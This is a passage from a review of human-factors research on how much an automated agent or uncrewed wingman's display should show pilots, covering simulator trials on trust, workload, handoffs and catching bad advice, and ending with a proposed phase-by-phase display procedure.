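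The panel seems to have lowered pilots' comprehension, mainly when handoffs were forced. In that case, the average score fell from 0.70 without the panel to 0.57 with it, compared with a drop from 0.85 to 0.82 when pilots could choose. Perhaps a workload graph is too much to follow when the software may also change who is doing what at any moment.

In the runs with voluntary handoffs, the transparent display averaged higher on efficiency, the radio task and projection. The opaque display averaged slightly higher on comprehension and the fuel task (83 against 79). These figures don't justify removing the panel.

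### Who decides when the software takes over

The evidence on handoffs is more consistent. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when pilots controlled the handoff and 0.64 when the software did. Scores on the radio task averaged 69 and 44 respectively, perhaps because a handoff forced by the software could arrive in the middle of a message. Perception was slightly better with forced handoffs, at 0.64 against 0.56.

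Some of the gain in comprehension may come from people remembering their own actions. One question was which tasks the software had recently been doing, and people who had approved each change would find that easier to answer. Knowing this is still useful in a cockpit, because a pilot who has lost track of whether the software is managing the fuel may leave it unmanaged.

Voluntary handoffs also give the pilot more decisions to make. Vogl and colleagues still expected the handoffs to lower workload, but they found no significant effect (p = .205).

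Their finding on trust should be read more narrowly than they read it. Trust, as they measured it, depended on whether the handoff was forced or chosen (p = .002, η² = .34) and not significantly on the display (p = .098). But the pilots' ratings of how well the automation performed stayed between 3.9 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale in all four conditions. The difference in trust came mostly from where the pilots looked. While the software was running the fuel task, pilots with forced handoffs spent 18 per cent (opaque display) and 33 per cent (transparent display) of their looking time on it, compared with 12 and 14 per cent when they had chosen the handoff. No other trust measure, taken alone, differed reliably between forced and chosen handoffs.

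This extra watching could be prudence as easily as distrust. Pilots have good reason to watch the fuel tanks if the software can hand back control of two draining tanks without warning. People who have a choice may also hand over a task only when they feel ready to stop watching it.

The researchers would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies such as an imminent collision, where the software should justify what it did and let the pilot take back control quickly. With a wingman, the equivalent of a forced handoff is a change of plan the pilot didn't approve. The pilot keeps control of the crewed jet, so the disruption may be smaller than in the Army trial, but the pilot still has to find out what the wingman is now doing.

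### An artificial co-pilot for helicopter crews

German researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion with an agent that also adapts to its users' workload. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) studied helicopter crews on complex simulated missions with several vehicles. The agent helped the crews manage the helicopter's systems and plan the mission.

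The agent is meant to behave like a restrained co-pilot. If the crew neglects an important task, the agent first draws their attention to it. If they are too busy to deal with it, the agent simplifies the task, for instance by offering a solution they can accept with one button. It takes over only as a last resort. In one simulated flight with such an agent, a pilot switched on the landing lights by mistake over an area that might have held enemies. A message explained the problem, and the pilot turned the lights off with a button on the control stick.

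An agent like this can confuse a crew because it may respond to the same oversight with a message one time and a takeover another. Roth and colleagues used the SAT model to design displays to help the crew see what the agent was doing to support them, understand why, and anticipate what it would do next. In their experiment, situation awareness and performance both improved.

In the trust questionnaires, crews also seemed to find the transparent agent more human-like. This is a doubtful benefit, because crews may trust a human-like agent as they would a competent colleague, whether or not it has earned that trust.

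The German and Army agents both adapted to workload, but their displays helped in different ways. The German agent's message about the landing lights identified a specific fault that the pilot could correct at once. The Army's graph showed aviators that workload was approaching a limit, but they could usually only wait for the software to act or suggest a handoff.

### Choosing where to land

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner is closer in purpose to a wingman's route planner. It recommends a runway and a route when an airliner can't continue to its destination. In an early simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind, and those who chose poorly for this reason tended to crash. The planner had calculated the risks, but its display did not make them clear.

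Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested increasingly detailed displays with 12 airline pilots. Lyons and colleagues published the study as an article in 2016. The plainest display showed the weather, the runway, the airport's facilities and the proposed route for each option. A fuller display added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 34 per cent. (A pilot who can't land on the first attempt can usually break off the approach and try again, so the other 66 per cent is not the chance of a crash.) The fullest display also rated the route, the approach and the runway separately and gave a reason for each rating, such as a crosswind that was too strong.

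These displays add information in a different order from the Army's. A pilot who saw the odds without the reasons had roughly Levels 1 and 3 but not Level 2, the combination that Chen and colleagues suggested for people short of time. The match is not exact, because the pilots could always work out a reason themselves from the underlying weather and runway data.

Each pilot went through six diversions on slides, with no time limit, and rated and ranked the options. In three of the six, the planner lacked a fact that the pilot had. For instance, its data didn't include a passenger's serious illness, so it could not rank an airport higher for being near a good hospital.

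Trust rose with each addition to the display, although only the difference between the plainest and fullest displays was significant. Workload did not change significantly. All 12 pilots preferred the fullest display, and one said "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed".

The pilots' safety ratings also moved closer to the planner's as the display showed more information. This is weak evidence about their judgement, because the fuller displays colour-coded the planner's ratings on the same scale the pilots used. Their rankings of the options are more informative, because they were told to use everything they knew for that task. In the table, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

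| | Plainest display | With odds | With odds and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the planner when it had all the facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Match with the planner when it lacked a fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Match with the pilots' pooled ranking when the planner lacked a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

With the plainest display, pilots largely ignored the planner's order when the planner lacked a fact. When they could read the planner's reasons, they followed its order more closely and moved away from the group's average ranking. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. The display's effect on these rankings was not significant, and the average comes from the same pilots' answers, so this is a warning to follow up and not a finding. It is still the closest these trials came to testing whether a fuller display helps pilots reject bad advice, and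 the change was in the wrong direction.

### Six airliners at once

A later experiment added time pressure and more aircraft. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots at a simulated ground station divert six airliners in each scenario. A newer version of the planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. The three displays again showed no odds, the odds alone, or the odds with reasons.

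The best available runway offered an 80 to 100 per cent chance of landing on the first attempt for half of the aircraft, but only 40 to 65 per cent for the others. The planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best.

Trust rose again as the display showed more information, and pilots checked less. They opened the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation more than 60 per cent of the time when the display left out the odds, and between 28 and 44 per cent of the time when it included them. For low-risk aircraft, they looked at alternatives 74 per cent of the time without the odds but only 38 per cent with them. For high-risk aircraft, they still looked at alternatives about three quarters of the time with every display.

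Once pilots could see which aircraft had poor odds, they spent less time on the safe ones and kept looking for better runways for the ones at risk, which is a sensible way to divide their attention. They seem to have trusted the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best runway.

Adding the reasons made no significant difference to how much pilots checked. A designer with room for only one of the two might therefore show the odds, at least for decisions of this kind. That would support Chen and colleagues' suggestion about Levels 1 and 3, though the pilots in the earlier study clearly liked having the reasons.

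Sadler and colleagues list greater agreement with the planner as an effect of transparency, but their test for it was not significant. Pilots accepted between 73 and 95 per cent of the recommendations across all conditions. When the odds were poor, six of the 12 pilots accepted every recommendation if they saw only the odds, and only two did if they also saw the reasons. Perhaps people who see a list of everything wrong with a runway are more inclined to look elsewhere, even when every other runway is worse.

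The recommended runway was always the best one, so the pilots lost nothing by checking less. That would change if the planner made mistakes. If pilots could discover a mistake only by opening the weather report or the chart, those who weren't shown the odds would have a chance to find more than 60% of mistakes, while those who were shown them would have a chance to find between 28% and 44%.

### Fighter pilots and their wingmen

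The trials with fighter pilots come closest to the job of supervising a wingman, but none compared a more transparent display with a less transparent one.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied the problem in flight. During live combat manoeuvres, a simulated agent appeared to control the pilot's own aircraft while the pilot worked on other tasks related to the fight. Pilots in this position have to divide their attention between those tasks and checking that the autopilot is flying safely. When an added system guided how they divided their attention, pilots performed better, trusted the automation more and had a lower workload.

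The system changed where pilots directed their attention without changing how many of the agent's reasons or forecasts they could see. This suggests that designers can help a busy pilot by signalling when to look at the agent, as well as by choosing what to show. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the autopilot was reliable enough to justify it.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes another Air Force trial, in which Lyons and colleagues had 13 experienced fighter pilots supervise four uncrewed wingmen in an immersive cockpit simulator. The pilots watched for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one wingman to strike a ground target. To vary reliability, the researchers made one wingman unreliable in four of the six scenarios.

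The researchers looked for a "pull-down effect", in which one bad machine lowers trust in all the others, but found no significant one. Pilots kept trusting the reliable wingmen that flew beside an unreliable one, which is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend. Workload was higher with the unreliable wingman. Giving the wingmen different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities did not affect trust.

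The experiment had only 13 pilots and could have missed a modest pull-down effect. Each pilot judged 24 wingmen, four in each of six scenarios, and only four of the 24 were faulty. Lyons said that other researchers need to repeat the study. The pilots were also looking for visible errors, and a wingman that confidently takes a wrong route because of a faulty receiver may look no different from a sound one.

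### A running score for trust

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) also varied how accurate the agent's advice was. The study tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Participants directed four wingmen from a tablet on missions against air defences. Each mission had five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. The tablet combined the wingmen's sensor readings into a confidence score, and participants were to treat a signal as a target if its score was above 80 per cent. On some missions the scores were misleading. Participants could check the scores against each wingman's own readings.

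People fill out most trust questionnaires after a mission, when they may have forgotten how they felt during it. Scielzo and Lin used the Continuous Online Numerical Score, a trust scale from 1 to 5 on the tablet. Participants could enter a rating whenever they liked, and the scale blinked after 45 seconds as a reminder. The main analysis gave more weight to ratings made soon after participants learned the result of a decision.

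The average score was 3.82 on the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 on the two with mostly bad advice. Participants also followed the advice less often when it was bad. This is evidence of calibration, but it can't be attributed to the display, because a report after each decision showed whether the signal had come from a real target, and participants soon learned how good the advice was. A pilot in combat often won't get that feedback.

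Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions anchor trust. According to the paper's text, trust was higher in a mission where three good recommendations came before two bad ones than in one where three bad ones came before two good ones. But the first mission also had more good recommendations, three out of five instead of two, so the order may not be the cause. The result is also harder to rely on because the paper's table gives different sequences from its text for two of the four missions.

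The running score was not significantly related to how accurately participants identified targets, but a questionnaire after each mission was, with a correlation of 0.41. The researchers also tried to detect changes in trust from heart rate, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensor and they lost much of the data.

Both authors work for CAE USA, a simulator and training company that funded the study, and they recommend a trust score that their own research group had already validated. The results could still be right, but these ties are a reason to want an independent test. A designer could use the score to see when a pilot's trust changes during a mission, but would also need to know whether the agent was right at that moment to judge whether the change was justified.

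The Air Force Research Laboratory has also had pilots supervise four uncrewed aircraft in a simulator, on two 45-minute missions. *Evaluating Pilots’ Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) announced the experiment before there were results. The experiment compares four identical aircraft with four that carry different amounts of fuel and weapons, so it concerns how pilots choose between aircraft, not how much information each aircraft should show them.

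### Why the results conflict

The Army trial's results differ less from those of the other trials than the conclusions suggest, because the Army's averages were better with the transparent display on several measures. The loss of comprehension and the lack of any drop in the aviators' rated workload still need explaining.

The content of the displays probably explains the most. Seeing the odds of a successful landing saved pilots work, since they could skip the weather report for a safe-looking runway. The Army's graph gave aviators one more thing to watch, on top of the lights, the radio and the fuel. If this is right, the Army trial is evidence against showing pilots an estimate of their own workload, but we can learn little from it about showing them why a wingman wants to turn south.

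Time pressure alone is a less convincing explanation, because Sadler and colleagues' pilots were in a hurry and still benefited from seeing the odds. But they sat at a ground station with nothing to fly, while the Army's aviators kept one hand on a joystick and listened to a radio. The helicopter crews also had heavy workloads, but two people could share them. In this respect, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 is more like the Army's aviators than like anyone in the trials that favoured transparency.

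Limited practice may also have affected the results. The pilots were experts at flying but not at this simulation. They trained until they scored at least 60 per cent on every task, learned how the automation worked, and had one short practice run with each combination of display and handoff. With months of use, they might have learned to read the graph at a glance or to ignore it.

Small samples make all of these explanations hard to test. When 12 pilots each use two displays, the average difference between displays must be at least about 0.9 times its standard deviation across pilots for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 24 pilots, it must be at least about 0.6 times. The airline trials could therefore have missed a moderate effect on workload or on the acceptance of bad advice, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that there was none.

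In the Australian experiments, students with fuller displays accepted more good advice but caught no more of the agent's errors. Neither the Army trial nor the airline trials counted how many wrong recommendations pilots accepted and rejected with each display, so they can't show whether pilots would do better than the students. The airline pilots' higher trust and reduced checking are what one would expect if pilots behaved like the students.

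## Setting how much to show, to whom and when

Designers have to decide how much of the available information a display shows the pilot at any one moment. The display can show every pilot the same amount for every decision, let the pilot open the details when they seem useful, or use software to adjust the amount to suit the pilot. So far, experiments have given little reason to prefer adjustable displays to fixed ones.

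### Letting the operator choose

The argument for letting people choose whether to see the details is that those who open them on purpose should read them more carefully and so catch more of the agent's errors. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Students picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles with advice from a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time.

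In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 100 missions on which the computer set a plain or a fuller display, in random order, and 50 on which they chose the display themselves. Before each mission, they had six seconds to look at the map without any advice, and then rated how hard the mission looked. When they could choose, they picked the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions. Twelve students never picked it and four always did. Students tended to pick it for missions that looked harder, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for missions on which they picked the plain display. They picked the fuller display only slightly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40 per cent of missions against 37).

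Students accepted 88 per cent of the right advice with the plain display, 92 per cent with the fuller one and 91 per cent when they could choose. Neither their sensitivity nor the share of errors they caught differed significantly across the three conditions. They rated the work as more demanding when they had to choose.

In the second experiment, 88 students completed a separate block of 50 missions with each arrangement. In the adjustable block, the plain display appeared first and a click added the rest. Students used the click in 43 per cent of missions, and 21 of them never did. Sensitivity and catch rates again did not differ significantly between arrangements. Students decided faster with the fixed fuller display than with the plain one, but the adjustable display saved no significant time. It did raise trust compared with the plain display, but higher trust is of little benefit without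 better accuracy.

The fixed fuller display did not significantly improve sensitivity over the plain one either, so there may have been little benefit for choice to increase. Practice seems to make the fuller display more useful. In the first block of the second experiment, it made no difference to sensitivity, but in the last block, students using it told good advice from bad better than students using the plain one (d = 0.60, a medium effect). Someone who opens the details on two missions in five also gets less practice at reading them than someone who always sees them.

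Leaving the choice to the operator is also a problem because people open the details when the mission looks hard, but the agent can be wrong when the mission looks easy. The Recommender made 10 errors in 50 missions. If students opened the details on about 41 per cent of missions, regardless of whether the advice was right, the details would have stayed closed for about six of the ten errors. A wingman's proposal to avoid a nonexistent radar may look routine, giving the pilot no reason to open the details.

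An earlier experiment had more favourable results for letting people choose what to see. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared people who requested information as they needed it with people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, those who could choose opened the details on 68 per cent of trials, decided faster and reported more trust, with similar accuracy. But stepping through everything is a slow way to read a display, and the comparison doesn't show that choosing is better than having everything on one screen.

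None of these arrangements started with the full display and let people hide parts of it. That default might be better for pilots, because they would see the reasons even if they would not have thought to ask for them, and it would be easy to test.

### Who gains from a fuller display

Even a fixed display may suit some people better than others. In a similar vehicle task, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, gave people no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount with each recommendation. They also measured each person's attention control, the ability to stay on what matters and disengage from what doesn't. Extra information helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but it didn't help people with lower attention control.

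This could help explain why average benefits are often modest, since the averages include people who didn't gain. Attention control may not be the cause of the difference, because people who score well on such tests may also be more motivated or better at arithmetic. The implications for fighter pilots are also unclear. Most may belong with the people who gained, because they have passed demanding selection. But a pilot who is talking on the radio and watching a threat has less attention to spare than on a quiet patrol, and may benefit as little from a full display as a distractible student.

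An air force could in principle test its pilots' attention and give the fuller display to those who score highly, but psychologists disagree about whether such a score measures a single ability. The Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* discusses a 2025 analysis by Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer and suggests that attention may be a mix of abilities that varies with the task. In *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, Lee and Engle (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that attention control is the mechanism underlying cognitive abilities in general.

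Squadrons could avoid the dispute by measuring the benefit directly with planted errors in a simulator, but they would need many errors per pilot. A pilot who catches 70 per cent of errors on average with either display, and sees ten errors with each, will typically show a difference of about 20 percentage points between the displays by chance alone. Ten errors per display are therefore far too few to tell which pilots need the full display.

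### A display that adjusts itself

Software that adjusts the display to the pilot has to estimate the pilot's state without interrupting the pilot. In the human state model, Lyons assumed that a system could sense workload and fatigue. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, instead inferred trust and workload from whether a person follows the advice and how long the person takes to respond, both of which any computer can record.

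Participants searched 15 buildings per mission in a simple online game. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but a participant in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury if gunmen were inside. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time. Its plainest report gave its finding and the recommendation. A medium version added a bar showing how much danger the sensor had registered, and the fullest version also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

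The researchers first modelled how people respond, using data from 196 people who had completed one mission with each display. The model describes each person by two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. It estimates how likely each state is to change depending on the recommendation, the display and whether the robot's previous advice was right. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the advice 98 per cent of the time and a person with low trust rejects it more than 99 per cent of the time. Answers take about 0.7 seconds on average when workload is low and 3 seconds when it is high.

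During a mission, the controller updates its estimate after every decision. At the start, it puts the chance that a new participant has high trust at 87 per cent. Suppose the participant rejects the first recommendation. Leaving aside any change in trust between decisions, which the full calculation includes, the new estimate is

P(high trust | rejects) = (0.871 × 0.0213) ÷ (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

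One rejection has cut the estimate from 87 per cent to 13.

The controller then works out what each display would probably lead to, on this building and later ones, and picks the one with the best expected score:

score = ζ × (decision score) + (1 − ζ) × (speed score)

Both scores are times in seconds, with a minus sign. The decision score is the time lost through the choice of armour, and the speed score is the time spent deciding. The designer sets ζ. With ζ at 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. With ζ at 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when the person very probably trusted the robot.

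Akash and colleagues tested the controller on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Among the fixed displays, people made the best decisions with the fullest one but took the longest to answer. With the controller, both speed and accuracy fell between those for the plainest and fullest fixed displays. At a ζ of 0.91, people decided better than with the fixed medium display but took longer. The controller therefore lets a designer choose a point on the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The study didn't include a display that switched at random, showing the images equally often, so it can't establish whether estimating trust and workload contributed to the results.

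This method has several weaknesses that would show up with a pilot. It cannot distinguish a justified rejection from distrust. Someone who checks the thermal images, sees gunmen and rightly overrules the robot gives the controller the same evidence as someone who never believes the robot. The method also treats a slow answer as a sign of high workload, when the pilot may have been reading carefully or looking at another aircraft.

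A deeper problem with the scoring rule is that it has no term for how well a person can tell a good proposal from a bad one, which is what giving a pilot more information is meant to improve. The model calculates the decision score from the average odds that a recommendation of that kind is right, and assumes that a person's agreement is unrelated to whether this particular one is right. When the robot recommends light armour, agreeing adds 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23) and refusing adds 7, so the controller improves its score by lowering trust. When the robot recommends heavy armour, agreeing adds 7 seconds and refusing adds 17, so the controller improves its score by raising trust. In both cases, it is adjusting how readily people agree.

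Akash and colleagues also acknowledge that they modelled trust and workload as independent, and that they fitted the model to people whose display never changed during a mission, although the controller sometimes changed it from one building to the next. They recommend trying the method in flight or driving simulators. The later Army trial with aviators gives a reason for caution, although it adapted the pilot's tasks rather than the display. Vogl and colleagues found that comprehension was worse when software made the changes without asking.

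### Making each item quicker to read

If a full display takes too long to read, a designer can change how it looks before deciding what to leave out. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a collection of methods for the US Army, adopts thirteen principles from the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues. Several directly affect reading time: placing items that a person has to compare together, showing predictions so that nobody has to work them out, keeping information on the screen so that nobody has to remember it, making symbols look like what they stand for, and giving a colour the same meaning everywhere.

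The IMPACT displays illustrate the advice about comparison. In the first experiment, participants had to compare the factors behind plans A and B slice by slice across two pie charts, one above the other. They also made little use of the map. For the second experiment, the designers put both plans on the same four scales, so the plan with the higher circle was better on that factor. Wider columns marked the factors that mattered more. A hollow circle meant the agent was unsure, and a sentence at the same height on the screen explained why. Cha and colleagues think the new format contributed to the good results, but nobody tested the old and new formats with the same content.

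A map can show forecasts as well as positions. In a display for drone swarms by Fuchs and colleagues, dark shading marks the ground a drone has already covered, and light shading marks the ground it will cover before its battery runs out. A yellow line means that the drone can reach its next point but not get home, and a red line means that it can't reach the point at all. Operators don't have to read numbers to see how far a drone can go or whether it can get home.

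Uncertainty is harder to show graphically. Cha and colleagues cite an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people had to decide whether an icon stood for a friendly or a hostile object. Blurring the icon in proportion to the uncertainty worked better than blurring it and adding a probability. Riveiro and colleagues tested a threat-identification display that used red circles to show how uncertain an aircraft's position was and line thickness to show how uncertain the sensor reading was. People who saw these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. Schmidt found that graphics did slightly better than text at showing whether an aircraft would arrive early or late. Bisantz concludes more broadly that people sort uncertainty into a few categories whatever the format, so three degrees of blur may be as useful as a percentage.

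These studies tested particular displays, and the thirteen principles as a set are still better described as good practice than as a proven method. Showing information graphically also has drawbacks. In a driving simulator, *Automation Transparency* found that showing the car's uncertainty visually helped people match their trust to it, but significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Cha and colleagues warn that marking uncertainty may be of little use under severe time pressure.

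For the radar detour, the map could show the 25-kilometre circle as a dashed line, with a solid circle inside it for the reach that the agent assumed. Labelled "type?", the two circles would replace a sentence of about a dozen words. The radar's symbol could be hollow when only the wingman's receiver has reported it and filled when another aircraft has confirmed it. Pilots would have to learn these markings beforehand, and the designer would have to check that busy pilots still notice a hollow symbol.

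Grouping is another way to shorten an explanation. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied how to explain the scores that an agent assigns to different situations. A wingman might score dozens of combinations of terrain and threat, and a display could collapse them into "safe", "slow" and "avoid". Their method chooses the groups by maximising

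I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the detailed situation, Y is the agent's score and Z is the group shown to the person. The first term measures how much information the group gives about the score, and the second measures how much detail the group carries. A larger β gives fewer, coarser groups. In experiments on two simple tasks, rated workload was higher with more complex groupings, and understanding was poorer with groupings that predicted the score less accurately. The pattern for understanding did not appear on one of its two measures in the task with the more complicated pictures. A designer could use a small β for planning and a large one for combat, giving a long and a short form of the same explanation.

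### A procedure from planning to debriefing

The mission phase is a better basis for changing the display than an estimate of the pilot's trust, because a missile warning or a switch on the control stick is an unambiguous signal, and pilots can learn in advance what will disappear from the screen. The table shows one way to do this. "Experiment" means at least one experiment, usually with students, supports the step. "Expert judgement" means researchers or pilots recommend the step without such an experiment.

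| Phase | What the pilot gets | Support | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | All three levels at length, the assumptions that would change the plan, and what the wingman may do without asking | Experiment for explaining the agent beforehand; expert judgement for agreeing its limits | After the briefing, pilots can't predict what the wingman will do when it meets a radar |
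| Transit, with no proposal | Level 1 on the map | Neither | Pilots notice late that a wingman has left its task |
| Transit, with a proposal | All three levels, starting with the assumption most likely to change the pilot's mind | Experiment for the content; neither for the order | Pilots accept more planted errors than they do with Level 1 alone |
| Engagement, with tens of seconds | The action, the expected outcome and the key assumption, drawn on the map, with the reasons one touch away | Expert judgement | Answers come too late, or pilots miss errors that they catch in transit |
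| Engagement, with a few seconds | A countdown or a short notice while the wingman acts within agreed limits | Neither, for wingmen | Pilots cancel sound manoeuvres, or don't know afterwards what the wingman is doing |
| Debriefing | All three levels beside the recorded sensor data | Expert judgement | Reruns of the flight contradict the stated reasons, or the same error gets past the squadron again |

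The main support for planning is the collision-avoidance experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Students in that experiment learned beforehand which factors the aid used.

In transit, the full display should be on by default. The students in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* left the details closed on more than half of the missions where they had the choice, and a pilot with several minutes to spare loses little by having them in view. The base-defence experiments are the best evidence for showing all three levels here, because fuller displays helped people catch bad plans. The Australian experiments are a reason to check whether the display does the same for pilots. If pilots in a simulator accept more sound proposals but no fewer planted errors, the display is only making them more likely to agree, and the designer should look for the information that would have exposed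 the errors.

The display is cut most during an engagement, where the evidence is weakest. Chen and colleagues suggested dropping the agent's reasons under time pressure, and the airline pilots' experience with landing odds gives some support for this, but nobody has tested it on pilots in combat. A designer can test it by giving the same flawed proposals to pilots in transit and in a simulated fight. Pilots in the fight will miss more errors simply because they have less time, so half of them should keep the full display to isolate the effect of shortening it. If that half catches more errors than the other and still answers in time, the designer has cut too much.

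The nearest precedent for showing pilots that a wingman must act within seconds is the pair of chevrons in the F-16's ground-collision system, but that system's only purpose is to prevent collisions with the ground. A similar countdown for a wingman might tempt pilots to cancel manoeuvres they have no time to judge, so the simulator should record how often the cancelled manoeuvres were sound.

A debriefing tool can show everything, since nobody needs an immediate answer. It should also replay what was on the pilot's screen at each decision. If a pilot approved a detour around a false radar, the squadron needs to know whether the warning never appeared, appeared but went unread, or disappeared when the fight began, because each problem needs a different fix.
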